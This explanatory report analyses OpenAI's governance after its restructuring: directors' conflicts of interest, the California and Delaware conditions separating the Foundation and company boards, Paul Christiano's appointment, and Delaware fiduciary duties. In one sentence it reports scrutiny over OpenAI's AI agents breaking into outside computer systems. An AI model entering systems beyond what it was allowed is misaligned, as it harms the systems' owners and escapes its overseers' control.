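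These limits are unlikely to affect Vince. BNY has annual revenue of around $20 billion, so under the New York rule he would lose his independence only if BNY paid OpenAI roughly $400 million in a year. A startup with revenue of $150 million would reach the limit at $3 million. A company of that size that built its main product on OpenAI's models could easily spend more, so Taylor might not count as independent under the New York rule. He probably would under Nasdaq's rule, since 5% of OpenAI's revenue is at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether Taylor, who chairs both boards, may sit on the audit committee could therefore depend on the choice of exchange.

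Even when a director is below these limits, the company's board has to decide whether the director has some other relationship that matters. Paragraph 15 also leaves this decision to the board, which is ordinary and somewhat weakens the critics' objection. Its lack of any fixed limit that an outsider could check is more unusual.

Neither exchange disqualifies directors just because they also sit on the controlling holder's board. The federal rule on audit committees exempts people who serve on the boards of both a company and its affiliate, as long as they meet the other requirements and receive only ordinary directors' pay. All these rules are mainly meant to protect stockholders from managers who might favor themselves. Directors who own a lot of the company's stock can still qualify, because they have a financial reason to watch the managers closely. The Foundation's directors have to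 protect a public purpose, sometimes at the stockholders' expense, and a person can pass every exchange test without being well placed to do that.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has the largest known interests. On 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court saw a list of Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) put their total value at more than $2 billion. Analytics Drift said the list covered nine companies and gave values as of 31 December 2025.

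*Sam Altman has $2 billion stake in OpenAI-linked firms* (Rajan, 2026) gives the amounts for three of them: $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on extending healthy lifespan. These three stakes alone total about $2.6 billion.

Helion has drawn the most attention. According to Analytics Drift, Altman owned about a third of the company and chaired its board until March 2026, stepping down while Helion and OpenAI were negotiating a larger deal. Analytics Drift also reported that Helion had already agreed to power OpenAI's future data centers. Five months later, the *OpenAI Report Card* described the two companies as still in talks over a power purchase. Both accounts could be right if the talks are about buying more electricity than the existing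 agreement covers.

The US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman in May about another Helion proposal. It cited news reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. The committee requested documents by 22 May.

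At the reported price, Altman's $1.7 billion stake would have increased sixfold to more than $10 billion on paper, before any dilution by new investors. He would not have received OpenAI's money directly unless he sold shares, but the higher valuation could have helped him borrow against the stake or sell some of it later at a better price.

Altman has repeatedly said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI. In court he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. He also testified that he gave OpenAI $3.75 million when it started and later gave employees equity interests worth several times as much.

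Because Altman owns little of OpenAI, he has less reason than most chief executives to favor the company's stockholders over its mission, which is roughly what the nonprofit's founders wanted. But owning so little worsens his conflict of interest over Helion. An executive with a large shareholding who overpaid a supplier would lose some of his own money. If OpenAI overpaid Helion, Altman would lose very little through his interest in OpenAI and could gain a good deal through his interest in Helion.

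Altman denies wrongdoing and says he follows corporate rules to avoid conflicts, according to Outlook Business. A stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI got a bad deal, and OpenAI has its own reason to talk to Helion because it is looking for huge amounts of electricity. The board has to judge whether people without a stake negotiated and approved the terms.

### The other directors' ties

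The *OpenAI Report Card* says that evidence from the Musk case revealed a similar problem with Cerebras. About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned Cerebras stock. The review does not give the size of their holdings, which makes the conflict hard to weigh. But a contract that large could greatly increase a chip startup's value, so even a modest holding might have gained a lot.

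OpenAI Group's board had seven members at the time. If Altman and D'Angelo had both recused themselves, the five remaining directors would have been enough to make a proper decision on the contract.

Taylor has a different kind of interest through Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has named Sierra a "Frontier Partner." Taylor benefits if OpenAI's models are good, cheap and available on time, so a decision to hold back a model, or to raise prices for companies that build on it, could hurt his business. OpenAI could also start selling a product that competes with Sierra's, and Taylor, as OpenAI's chair, would then know a rival's plans. D'Angelo faces much the same issue through Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to chatbots from several developers and is a major OpenAI customer.

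Nubank and BNY are also customers, large enough for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Not for Private Gain warned that this might create conflicts of interest for Vélez and Vince. These are probably the weakest of the listed ties. Banks buy from many technology suppliers, and neither Nubank nor BNY depends on OpenAI to survive. Banks also have strong reasons to want a supplier that takes security seriously. A rise in a model's price or a month's delay in its release would have little effect on either man's fortune.

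OpenAI also sells to so many large businesses that a ban on customers' executives would rule out much of the usual pool of company directors. But the Foundation does not have to recruit from that pool. Its board already includes a physician, a retired general and a lawyer whom Not for Private Gain did not list as having commercial ties.

Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The fund gains when AI companies in general need more computing power, whether or not it has a contract with OpenAI. A stock exchange would be unlikely to object to this tie. It matters more under a definition of independence based on the mission, because a director might someday have to decide that OpenAI should build less or go more slowly.

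Three of the nine people who direct the company have financial interests that favor faster growth. Altman gains if OpenAI buys more electricity from Helion, he and D'Angelo gain if it buys more Cerebras chips, and Ogunlesi's firm gains if demand for data centers keeps rising. No director is known to have a financial interest in slower growth.

### Recusal and disclosure

A director with a conflict usually recuses himself or herself by leaving the discussion and not voting. This works well for a single contract. Altman can stay out of the board's decision on Helion, and D'Angelo can stay out of its decision on Cerebras. Recusal works less well for decisions about the annual budget or how quickly to train the next model, because these affect every supplier at once, and a board cannot excuse three or four members whenever it discusses the company's growth.

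The clearest recusal on the public record covers Christiano's government work, not OpenAI's contracts. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government post he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This protects the government's work from a conflict with his role at the Foundation. The inclusion of other companies' models matters because a test of a competitor's model could also affect OpenAI.

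OpenAI could answer many questions about its directors by publishing its findings. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to state which directors it considers independent, what standard the board used, and who sits on the three committees. OpenAI could disclose all of this without revealing the terms of a commercial contract.

A listing would probably require much of the same disclosure. Under federal rules, a company that sells shares to the public must name its independent directors and describe the kinds of transactions its board considered in judging their independence. It must also report most dealings above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, which would presumably include any large agreement with Helion. Because OpenAI's first filing was confidential, investors will not see these details until it publishes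 a prospectus.

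## The attorneys general's conditions on separating the boards

A director can sit on both boards and still count as independent under paragraph 15 of the California memorandum. The attorneys general limited the overlap through two other conditions. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not be a director of OpenAI Group, and at least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board by 28 October 2026.

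California and Delaware both imposed these conditions. California's are in the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. Delaware's are in the Statement of No Objection (the "Delaware statement") that Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a day later. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized them in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

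### The committee chair

Paragraph 10 of the memorandum requires the SSC's chair to be a Foundation director and bars the chair from OpenAI Group's board. It names Zico Kolter as the first chair, but the rule also applies to his successors. Delaware set the same condition. Because the SSC can halt a model's release, its chair is the director whose divided loyalty could do the most harm.

A chair who is not on OpenAI Group's board might not know what the company is doing, so the states gave the chair "full observation rights" to attend every meeting of the board and its committees without voting. Startup investors often negotiate for observers too, but their agreements usually let the company exclude the observer when, for example, the directors are getting legal advice, and paragraph 10 contains no such exception.

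The chair also receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. If managers do not tell the directors about an incident, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it, although the SSC may learn of it through its own oversight powers. The chair does not seem entitled to a one-off paper on another subject, such as the terms of a supply contract, but Kolter could still listen to the directors discuss it.

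The condition covers only the chair. Every other member of the SSC may be a shared director.

### One more director within a year

Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum required at least one current Foundation director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice described its version as requiring at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI wrote on its structure page that a second Foundation director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board and become a non-voting observer at the company.

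All three versions produce the same total of two directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, read paragraph 14 to mean that at least two directors must differ between the boards, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also reported the requirement as two. The number does not change with the size of the Foundation's board. Two directors would have been 22% of the nine-member board at closing and are 18% of the current eleven. If the Foundation added nine more shared directors, the proportion would fall to 10% and the Foundation would still comply.

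The second director has fewer guaranteed rights than the chair, because paragraph 10 gives only the chair the right to attend meetings and receive papers. OpenAI offered the second director an observer's seat voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw the seat without breaching paragraph 14.

Paragraph 14 sets a deadline for the separation but does not say how long it must last. The natural reading is that it must continue, since a director who left the company's board for a week and then returned would defeat the purpose. Vacancies are harder to deal with because the memorandum does not set a period for finding a replacement. If Kolter resigned and the other Foundation-only director became chair, the Foundation would satisfy paragraph 10 immediately but would be one director short under paragraph 14.

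### What neither state required

Neither attorney general required a majority of the Foundation's directors to stay off OpenAI Group's board. They did not require the two boards to have different chairs, and Bret Taylor chairs both. They did not require the Foundation to have a separate chief executive, and they did not bar Sam Altman from taking that job. As of September 2026, the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive, according to Not for Private Gain.

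A majority of Foundation-only directors would be a much bigger change than the states asked for. A board of eleven would need six of them, four more than the Foundation has now. The Foundation could move four shared directors off the company's board, which would leave five people there until it appointed others. To keep all nine shared directors in both roles, it would have to recruit eight more Foundation-only directors, for a board of 19.

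The two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board cannot outvote the nine who do, so they cannot on their own replace the company's board or refuse a request to give up the Class N stock. The Foundation's directors elect and remove one another, so the nine could also dismiss the other two, although they would then need to find a new SSC chair from outside the company's board.

Having two Foundation-only directors is still more useful than having one. When most of a board has a conflict of interest, it can give the decision to a special committee of directors without one. Delaware courts tend to be more suspicious of these committees when they have only one member. Before September 2026, the Foundation had too few Foundation-only directors to form a larger committee from them.

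The attorneys general tried to control how directors make decisions much more than who the directors are. OpenAI Group's charter forbids its directors from considering profit when deciding safety and security issues, and shared directors must take annual training on their duties to each corporation. The training requirement shows that both attorneys general expected the overlap to continue after the first year.

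### The appointment of Paul Christiano

For more than ten months, the Foundation announced nothing that would meet the second condition. David Vélez and Robin Vince became directors in July 2026, but they joined both boards. In early September, Not for Private Gain rated compliance with paragraph 14 "to be determined" and urged OpenAI to name someone promptly.

On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, and that he would attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Contrary to the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, which would have left the condition unmet.

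Christiano is well known in AI safety. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Not for Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director with expertise in safety and security, and he fits that description.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of rapid AI progress leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he was joining because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion." He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's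 safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behavior and results they can verify.

In a footnote to the same LessWrong statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

Some LessWrong readers doubted Christiano's independence. One wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with less integrity. Another asked whether Christiano had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly before. He also said that he owns no OpenAI equity and had none when he joined the government.

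Another commenter thought the role was defensible and trusted Christiano to resign and publicly explain why if the board proved ineffective. A public resignation may be the strongest pressure available to a director who can easily be outvoted. It would damage OpenAI most around a stock market listing, when investors and regulators would be paying close attention.

The timing of the appointment has drawn criticism. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that he was joining while OpenAI faced scrutiny because its AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The *OpenAI Report Card* argued that the appointment looked more like public relations than proactive governance. OpenAI may well have wanted good publicity, but it also had an approaching legal deadline, which it could have met by appointing someone much less critical of the industry.

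### Whether a new director satisfies the condition

OpenAI had described an existing director leaving the company's board. Instead, it kept that board unchanged and added a new person to the Foundation's board. The table compares this with each version of the condition.

| Source | Condition | Does Christiano's appointment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California memorandum, paragraph 14 | One "current" Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board | Depends on the date to which "current" refers |
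| Delaware's press release | Two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, are not on the company's board | Yes |
| OpenAI's structure page | A second Foundation director "transitions" off the company's board and becomes an observer | Same result, but not by the method described |

The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the date of the memorandum, 27 October 2025, it covers only the nine people who were directors then, and Christiano was not one of them. On that reading, the Foundation would have had to move one of the eight shared directors off the company's board while keeping that person on its own. Larry Summers's departure did not achieve this, because he left both boards. If "current" refers to whoever is a director at the deadline, Christiano counts.

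The wording gives the stricter reading some support. Anyone serving on a board is a current director, so "currently" adds nothing unless it refers to the people in office at signing. Paragraph 3 of the California memorandum uses the word in this way, to describe the mission as it stood at signing. OpenAI's promise of a "transition" also fits the idea that the parties had an existing director in mind.

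The looser reading better fits the condition's purpose, which is to give the Foundation a second director with no duty to the company. Christiano fills that role at least as well as a transferred director would. He also took no part in the company's decisions during its first year, so he will not have to judge his own earlier votes. A transfer in September would have left eight shared directors on a Foundation board of ten (80%), compared with nine of eleven now (about 82%).

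OpenAI's critics have not argued for the stricter reading. In November 2025 Not for Private Gain cited the one-year condition when it asked the Foundation to appoint someone new. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which criticizes OpenAI on almost every other point, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. A court would probably reach the same conclusion, although the condition would have been clearer without the word "current."

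Delaware's press release only summarizes the condition, which is in paragraph 12 of the Delaware statement. Not for Private Gain treats that paragraph as equivalent to California's paragraph 14 and paraphrases both as requiring at least one nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment meets the condition as paraphrased.

Neither attorney general appears to have commented publicly on whether the appointment complies. The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment built on commitments made during both states' reviews, but did not identify a condition it fulfilled. California's view matters most in practice, because its attorney general and the Foundation are the only parties to the memorandum.

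### How the attorneys general and OpenAI justify the overlap

Both attorneys general presented the agreements as a success. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and safety would be prioritized, and he promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings said she was pleased that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security."

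The Delaware Department of Justice listed three aims of Jennings's review, which began in October 2024: to put the safety mission before the company's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly in both money and access to technology. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. Separating the two boards' membership was not among the aims, which may explain why the states asked for so little separation.

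OpenAI has said little about the "fragmented governance" it wanted the overlap to prevent, but two boards with different members could disagree about a product launch or a large investment. Because the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, a serious disagreement could leave OpenAI Group without settled leadership while it was raising tens of billions of dollars.

That is a reasonable argument against two completely separate boards, but a weaker one for stopping at two Foundation-only directors, since a board with four or five of them could still have a majority of shared directors. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions," but it did not explain why two such people would be enough.

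### Why critics consider the conditions too weak

Not for Private Gain considered the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but saw the shared directors as one of the restructuring's main weaknesses. It argued that if these directors were loyal primarily to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors would be "effectively meaningless." It also argued that even conscientious people would struggle to keep track of which corporation they were serving at a given moment.

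The group therefore asked for more than a second Foundation-only director. It wanted the Foundation to have a chief executive who was independent of the company and knew enough about safety to oversee it, and it said Altman should be ineligible for the job. It also wanted the SSC to have full-time staff. By September 2026 it had found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated any staff to overseeing the company.

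The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It quoted a May 2026 letter to Bonta that said the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight." The concern about oversight is reasonable, but the claim about intent is doubtful. The attorneys general knew how far the boards overlapped, chose a small number, and required regular training for the directors who would remain on both.

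CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* collected other reactions at the time of the agreement. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest." Orson Aguilar, another member, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the for-profit it was supposed to oversee. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the agreement gave the SSC a fairly active role, but that its value would depend on who sat on the committee and how closely they were tied to OpenAI.

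Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. This overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though the decision lasted only days, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested two delays to models. Weissman's claim that the arrangement does not guarantee independence is better supported. He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation, a charity that a company sets up and runs in its own interest.

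### The proposal for an independent charity

Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI wanted a complete separation and argued that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to a new organization with no ties to the company. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta that April, had already accused the existing nonprofit of letting its assets be diverted for private profit.

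Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* made the same case to both attorneys general. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject OpenAI's proposal to give the existing nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen believed that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit enterprise since at least November 2023, and that a larger endowment would not help the public if the same people remained in charge of it.

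California has a similar precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit and moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. According to CalMatters, the insurer then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

An independent charity would have no shared directors, and it could spend its money without considering the effect on OpenAI's business. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the present Foundation might avoid paying for safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's own models. An independent charity could fund that research, or campaign for regulation that OpenAI opposes. It could also sell its shares without worrying about what the sale would suggest about the company.

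Separation would probably end the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. The foundations created from Blue Cross could improve Californians' health through grants, so they did not need to run an insurer. The OpenAI Foundation's mission concerns AGI itself, and a grantmaker with no authority over OpenAI would have to influence its models from outside. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have produced a separate nonprofit without that authority, and Not for Private Gain campaigned against it for that reason. OpenAI's critics were therefore divided over whether it was more important to get the money away from OpenAI's directors or to keep the nonprofit in charge.

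In principle, the attorneys general could have sought both by asking for the Class N stock to go to a charity with no shared directors. Outsiders could then have replaced the board of a business worth $500 billion. Investors who had demanded a more conventional structure would almost certainly have resisted.

The Foundation could separate the boards further without a new agreement. Two is the minimum number of Foundation-only directors, and the Foundation's board can appoint more by an ordinary vote. If all eleven directors voted, the two Foundation-only directors would need the support of four of the nine shared directors for a majority.

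## What a shared director owes to each corporation

The nine shared directors owe a fiduciary duty to each corporation. At the Foundation, they must serve the mission. At OpenAI Group, they must usually weigh the mission against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects, but on safety and security issues the company's charter lets them consider only the mission.

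Both corporations are chartered in Delaware, whose law divides fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the corporation's benefit, not their own or anyone else's. A diligent person can meet the duty of care on both boards, but loyalty is harder because a shared director must act for each corporation's benefit and not the other's.

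### The Foundation director's duty to the mission

According to paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, Foundation directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation, the mission and the Foundation's "public beneficiaries," and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission." The Delaware Department of Justice identifies those beneficiaries as all of humanity, whom the state's attorney general represents.

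Under this duty, investors' interests do not count for their own sake. A Foundation director may care about OpenAI Group's profits only as a means to the mission, since they make the Foundation richer and let it give more away. The old nonprofit board had much the same duty and applied it to the whole business. Foundation directors now apply it to fewer decisions, such as whom to appoint to the company's board, whether to give the approvals that the Class N stock requires, and how to spend the Foundation's money.

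Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete quoted on the day of closing, thought this duty partly made up for the overlap between the boards because it gives the attorneys general something to enforce. He is right in principle, since a shared director who votes at the Foundation to keep a reckless company board in place cannot defend that vote by saying it was good for the company. But an outsider would have to find out why the director voted that way, and neither board publishes its minutes.

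### The company director's duty to balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*) requires a PBC's directors to strike the three-way balance. OpenAI's structure page mentions the mission and "the broader interests of all stakeholders" but does not list the stockholders' financial interests separately.

The duty is easy to satisfy, because any informed and disinterested decision meets it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The section also rules out any duty to people who have an interest in the public benefit itself. The nine directors must serve the public at the Foundation, but the public therefore has no claim on them at OpenAI Group. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue there over the balance. Not for Private Gain (2025) noted in May 2025 that no reported case had enforced the duty.

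Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance the required interests by a director with no conflict of interest counts as neither, unless the charter provides otherwise.

Both protections depend on the director having no conflict of interest, a condition most directors of an ordinary PBC meet most of the time. But every OpenAI Group director also owes loyalty to the Foundation, its controlling stockholder, so all nine may lose these protections on a decision where the interests of the company and the Foundation conflict.

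The duty to balance can give directors of a PBC more freedom than directors of an ordinary company have. Under Revlon, a 1986 Delaware decision, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ruled in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park that this rule does not apply to PBCs. The court found a duty to maximize price inconsistent with a duty to balance, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the decision as the first on the subject.

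The ruling makes a shared director's position easier if anyone tries to buy OpenAI Group. Under Revlon, the nine might have had to favor the highest bidder as company directors and the most responsible bidder as Foundation directors. They can now prefer the most responsible bidder in both roles, provided they have considered what the stockholders would give up. The Delaware Supreme Court could still disagree.

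Before the final terms were known, Not for Private Gain argued that the Foundation's power to choose company directors would not by itself protect the mission. A director elected by the nonprofit owes the same balancing duty as one elected by investors. If that duty led a director to put profit first, the nonprofit could dismiss the director, but the replacement would face the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. The argument is correct about the duty but probably overstates how often it would require a director to put profit first. The test is so lenient that a replacement who preferred the mission could nearly always lawfully put it first.

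### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's charter makes an exception to this balancing for safety and security issues. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum and paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement both require this clause. Not for Private Gain called it the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

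The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule excludes its financial interests too. A company director deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is not allowed to consider how much a successful launch would raise the value of the Foundation's shares.

Directors may weigh the good that a model would do against the harm it might cause, because the mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity and a model on hold benefits nobody. The rule therefore doesn't require them to choose the safest option. They could also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier, and that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before a less careful developer does. This argument is about the mission, but in practice it could support the same decisions as an argument about profit. A court would find it hard to tell whether directors sincerely believed it or were using it to justify pursuing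 profit.

Neither attorney general published a definition of "safety and security issues." The wording covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise and its technology," including everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that capacity. This is slightly circular, because the SSC's job is to oversee safety and security, and it may mean that the committee can bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. The committee's full remit is in a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has not released. The phrase also determines what the committee can approve or refuse. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI how it interprets the phrase.

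The rule clearly covers some decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It almost certainly does not cover the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Lobbying is less clear, and Not for Private Gain regretted in November 2025 that the rule did not explicitly cover it, since a company might profit by opposing a law that would make AI safer. Releasing a model more slowly so that workers have time to adapt would serve the mission, but it may not be a safety decision.

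The uncertainty with the most money at stake is whether keeping a promise in the OpenAI Charter is a safety issue. In the Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise could destroy much of OpenAI Group's value. If the decision is a safety issue, the directors are not allowed to consider the stockholders' loss. Otherwise, they must weigh that loss, and a stockholder could challenge a decision that ignored it. OpenAI's leaders made the promise because they feared a race that left no time for safety precautions, which is a good reason to treat the decision as a safety issue.

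The rule may also have a legal weakness. According to the memorandum, it is consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which a board manages the company except as the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. But section 365 requires the three-way balance without mentioning charter exceptions, and the PBC provisions prevail where they differ from the rest of the corporation law. An investor could therefore argue that no charter can remove the requirement.

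No court appears to have considered this argument, and it would probably fail because investors bought their stock subject to the charter. Even if the balance applied, directors who postponed a dangerous product for the sake of the mission would have made a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

### Serving two corporations at once

Weinberger v. UOP (1983) is the leading Delaware case on directors who serve both a parent company and its subsidiary. The Signal Companies owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's internal information to study the purchase for Signal, and they concluded that it would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. UOP's other directors never saw the study and approved a sale at $21. Paying $24 instead of $21 would have lowered Signal's expected return by only 0.2 percentage points but given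 UOP's minority stockholders over $17 million more.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty to one corporation because the director also serves another. The shared directors owed UOP's minority stockholders the same loyalty as any other UOP director would. The court said shared directors must do what is best for both companies unless independent directors negotiate for the subsidiary or the shared directors stay out of the matter entirely.

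A secret study like Signal's is unlikely at OpenAI, because everyone on the company's board is also on the Foundation's. But the same overlap means that nobody on the company's board could bargain against the Foundation. Directors can follow the instruction "best for both" when a decision can help both corporations, but it gives them much less guidance when one corporation's gain is the other's loss.

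The conflict largely disappears when the parent owns the whole subsidiary. In Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern (1988), Panhandle owned all of Anadarko and was about to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own stockholders. Before the distribution, Anadarko's Panhandle-controlled board changed contracts between the two companies in Panhandle's favor. Anadarko sued after it became independent, and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary have to manage it only in the interests of the parent and its stockholders. Anadarko's directors owed no duty to its future stockholders.

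OpenAI Group cannot rely on Anadarko, because outsiders have owned part of OpenAI Group since its first day, when they held about 74%. Outsiders also had a financial interest in the earlier for-profit subsidiary, but its operating agreement put its duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit," as Not for Private Gain noted. Delaware lets limited liability companies rewrite their managers' duties this way but gives corporations much less freedom to do so. The mission-only rule restores the old priority only for safety and security issues.

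### When a conflicted director may vote

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, lets directors with a conflict attend the meeting, count toward the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) and vote. It also offers procedures that protect the decision if somebody challenges it later.

Before March 2025, the Delaware Code's *Interested directors; quorum* provided only that a contract that went through one of these procedures was not "void or voidable" solely because of the conflict. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) strengthened that protection. If directors follow an approved procedure, a court can no longer award damages against them or block the deal because of the conflict. The amendment also extended this protection to controlling stockholders. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025)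 called the new limits on claims significant.

If only some directors have an interest in a contract, the disinterested directors must know the material facts, and a majority of them must approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the contract or recommend it. A deal between a company and its controlling stockholder also requires such a committee, with the power to negotiate and reject the deal. The alternatives are a vote of the disinterested stockholders or proof that the deal was fair.

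The Foundation is a controlling stockholder under section 144 because it has a majority of the votes for OpenAI Group's directors. An OpenAI Group director is disinterested in a deal with the Foundation only if the director has no relationship with the Foundation that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the director's objectivity. The section does not specify whether a seat on the controlling stockholder's board is such a relationship, and after Weinberger it would be risky to assume that it isn't.

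The Foundation has two directors who owe no duties to OpenAI Group, but every director of the company also owes duties to the Foundation. If shared directors do not qualify, the company therefore has nobody who can serve on the committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince could have served if the Foundation had appointed them only to the company's board in July 2026. Under section 144, appointment by an interested party is not in itself evidence that a director is biased.

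A stock market listing could make this easier for the company. Section 144 presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director meets the stock exchange's independence standards with respect to both the company and its controlling stockholder. Those standards allow a director to sit on the controlling stockholder's board, so OpenAI Group could probably treat many of its shared directors as disinterested in a deal with the Foundation. A challenger would need "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise. The directors would still owe both duties, but an investor would find it much harder to claim a breach.

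Section 144 does not protect a decision that violates the company's charter or a binding agreement with a government authority. A committee's approval should therefore not protect directors who consider profit when deciding a safety issue.

### How far section 144 reaches a nonprofit

The Foundation has no stockholders. OpenAI's lawyers set it up in December 2015 as a "non-stock corporation" (OpenAI, *Certificate of Incorporation*, 2015). Delaware applies most of its corporation law to such entities through section 114, which *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* calls a "translator" provision. The section replaces "stockholders" with "members" and "board of directors" with "governing body" in much of that law.

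Section 144 therefore applies to the Foundation, except that section 114 of the Delaware Code prevents nonprofits from using a stockholder vote to approve a contract in which directors have an interest. The exception makes sense at the Foundation because its directors are its only members, so they would be approving their own conflict a second time. Section 114 also exempts nonprofits from the PBC provisions, so section 365 does not permit a Foundation director to balance the mission against investors' interests.

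Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation needs a committee of two disinterested directors to make a protected decision about a deal with the company. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only candidates. If either left or had a conflict of his own, the Foundation could use this procedure only if it was willing to consider some shared directors disinterested.

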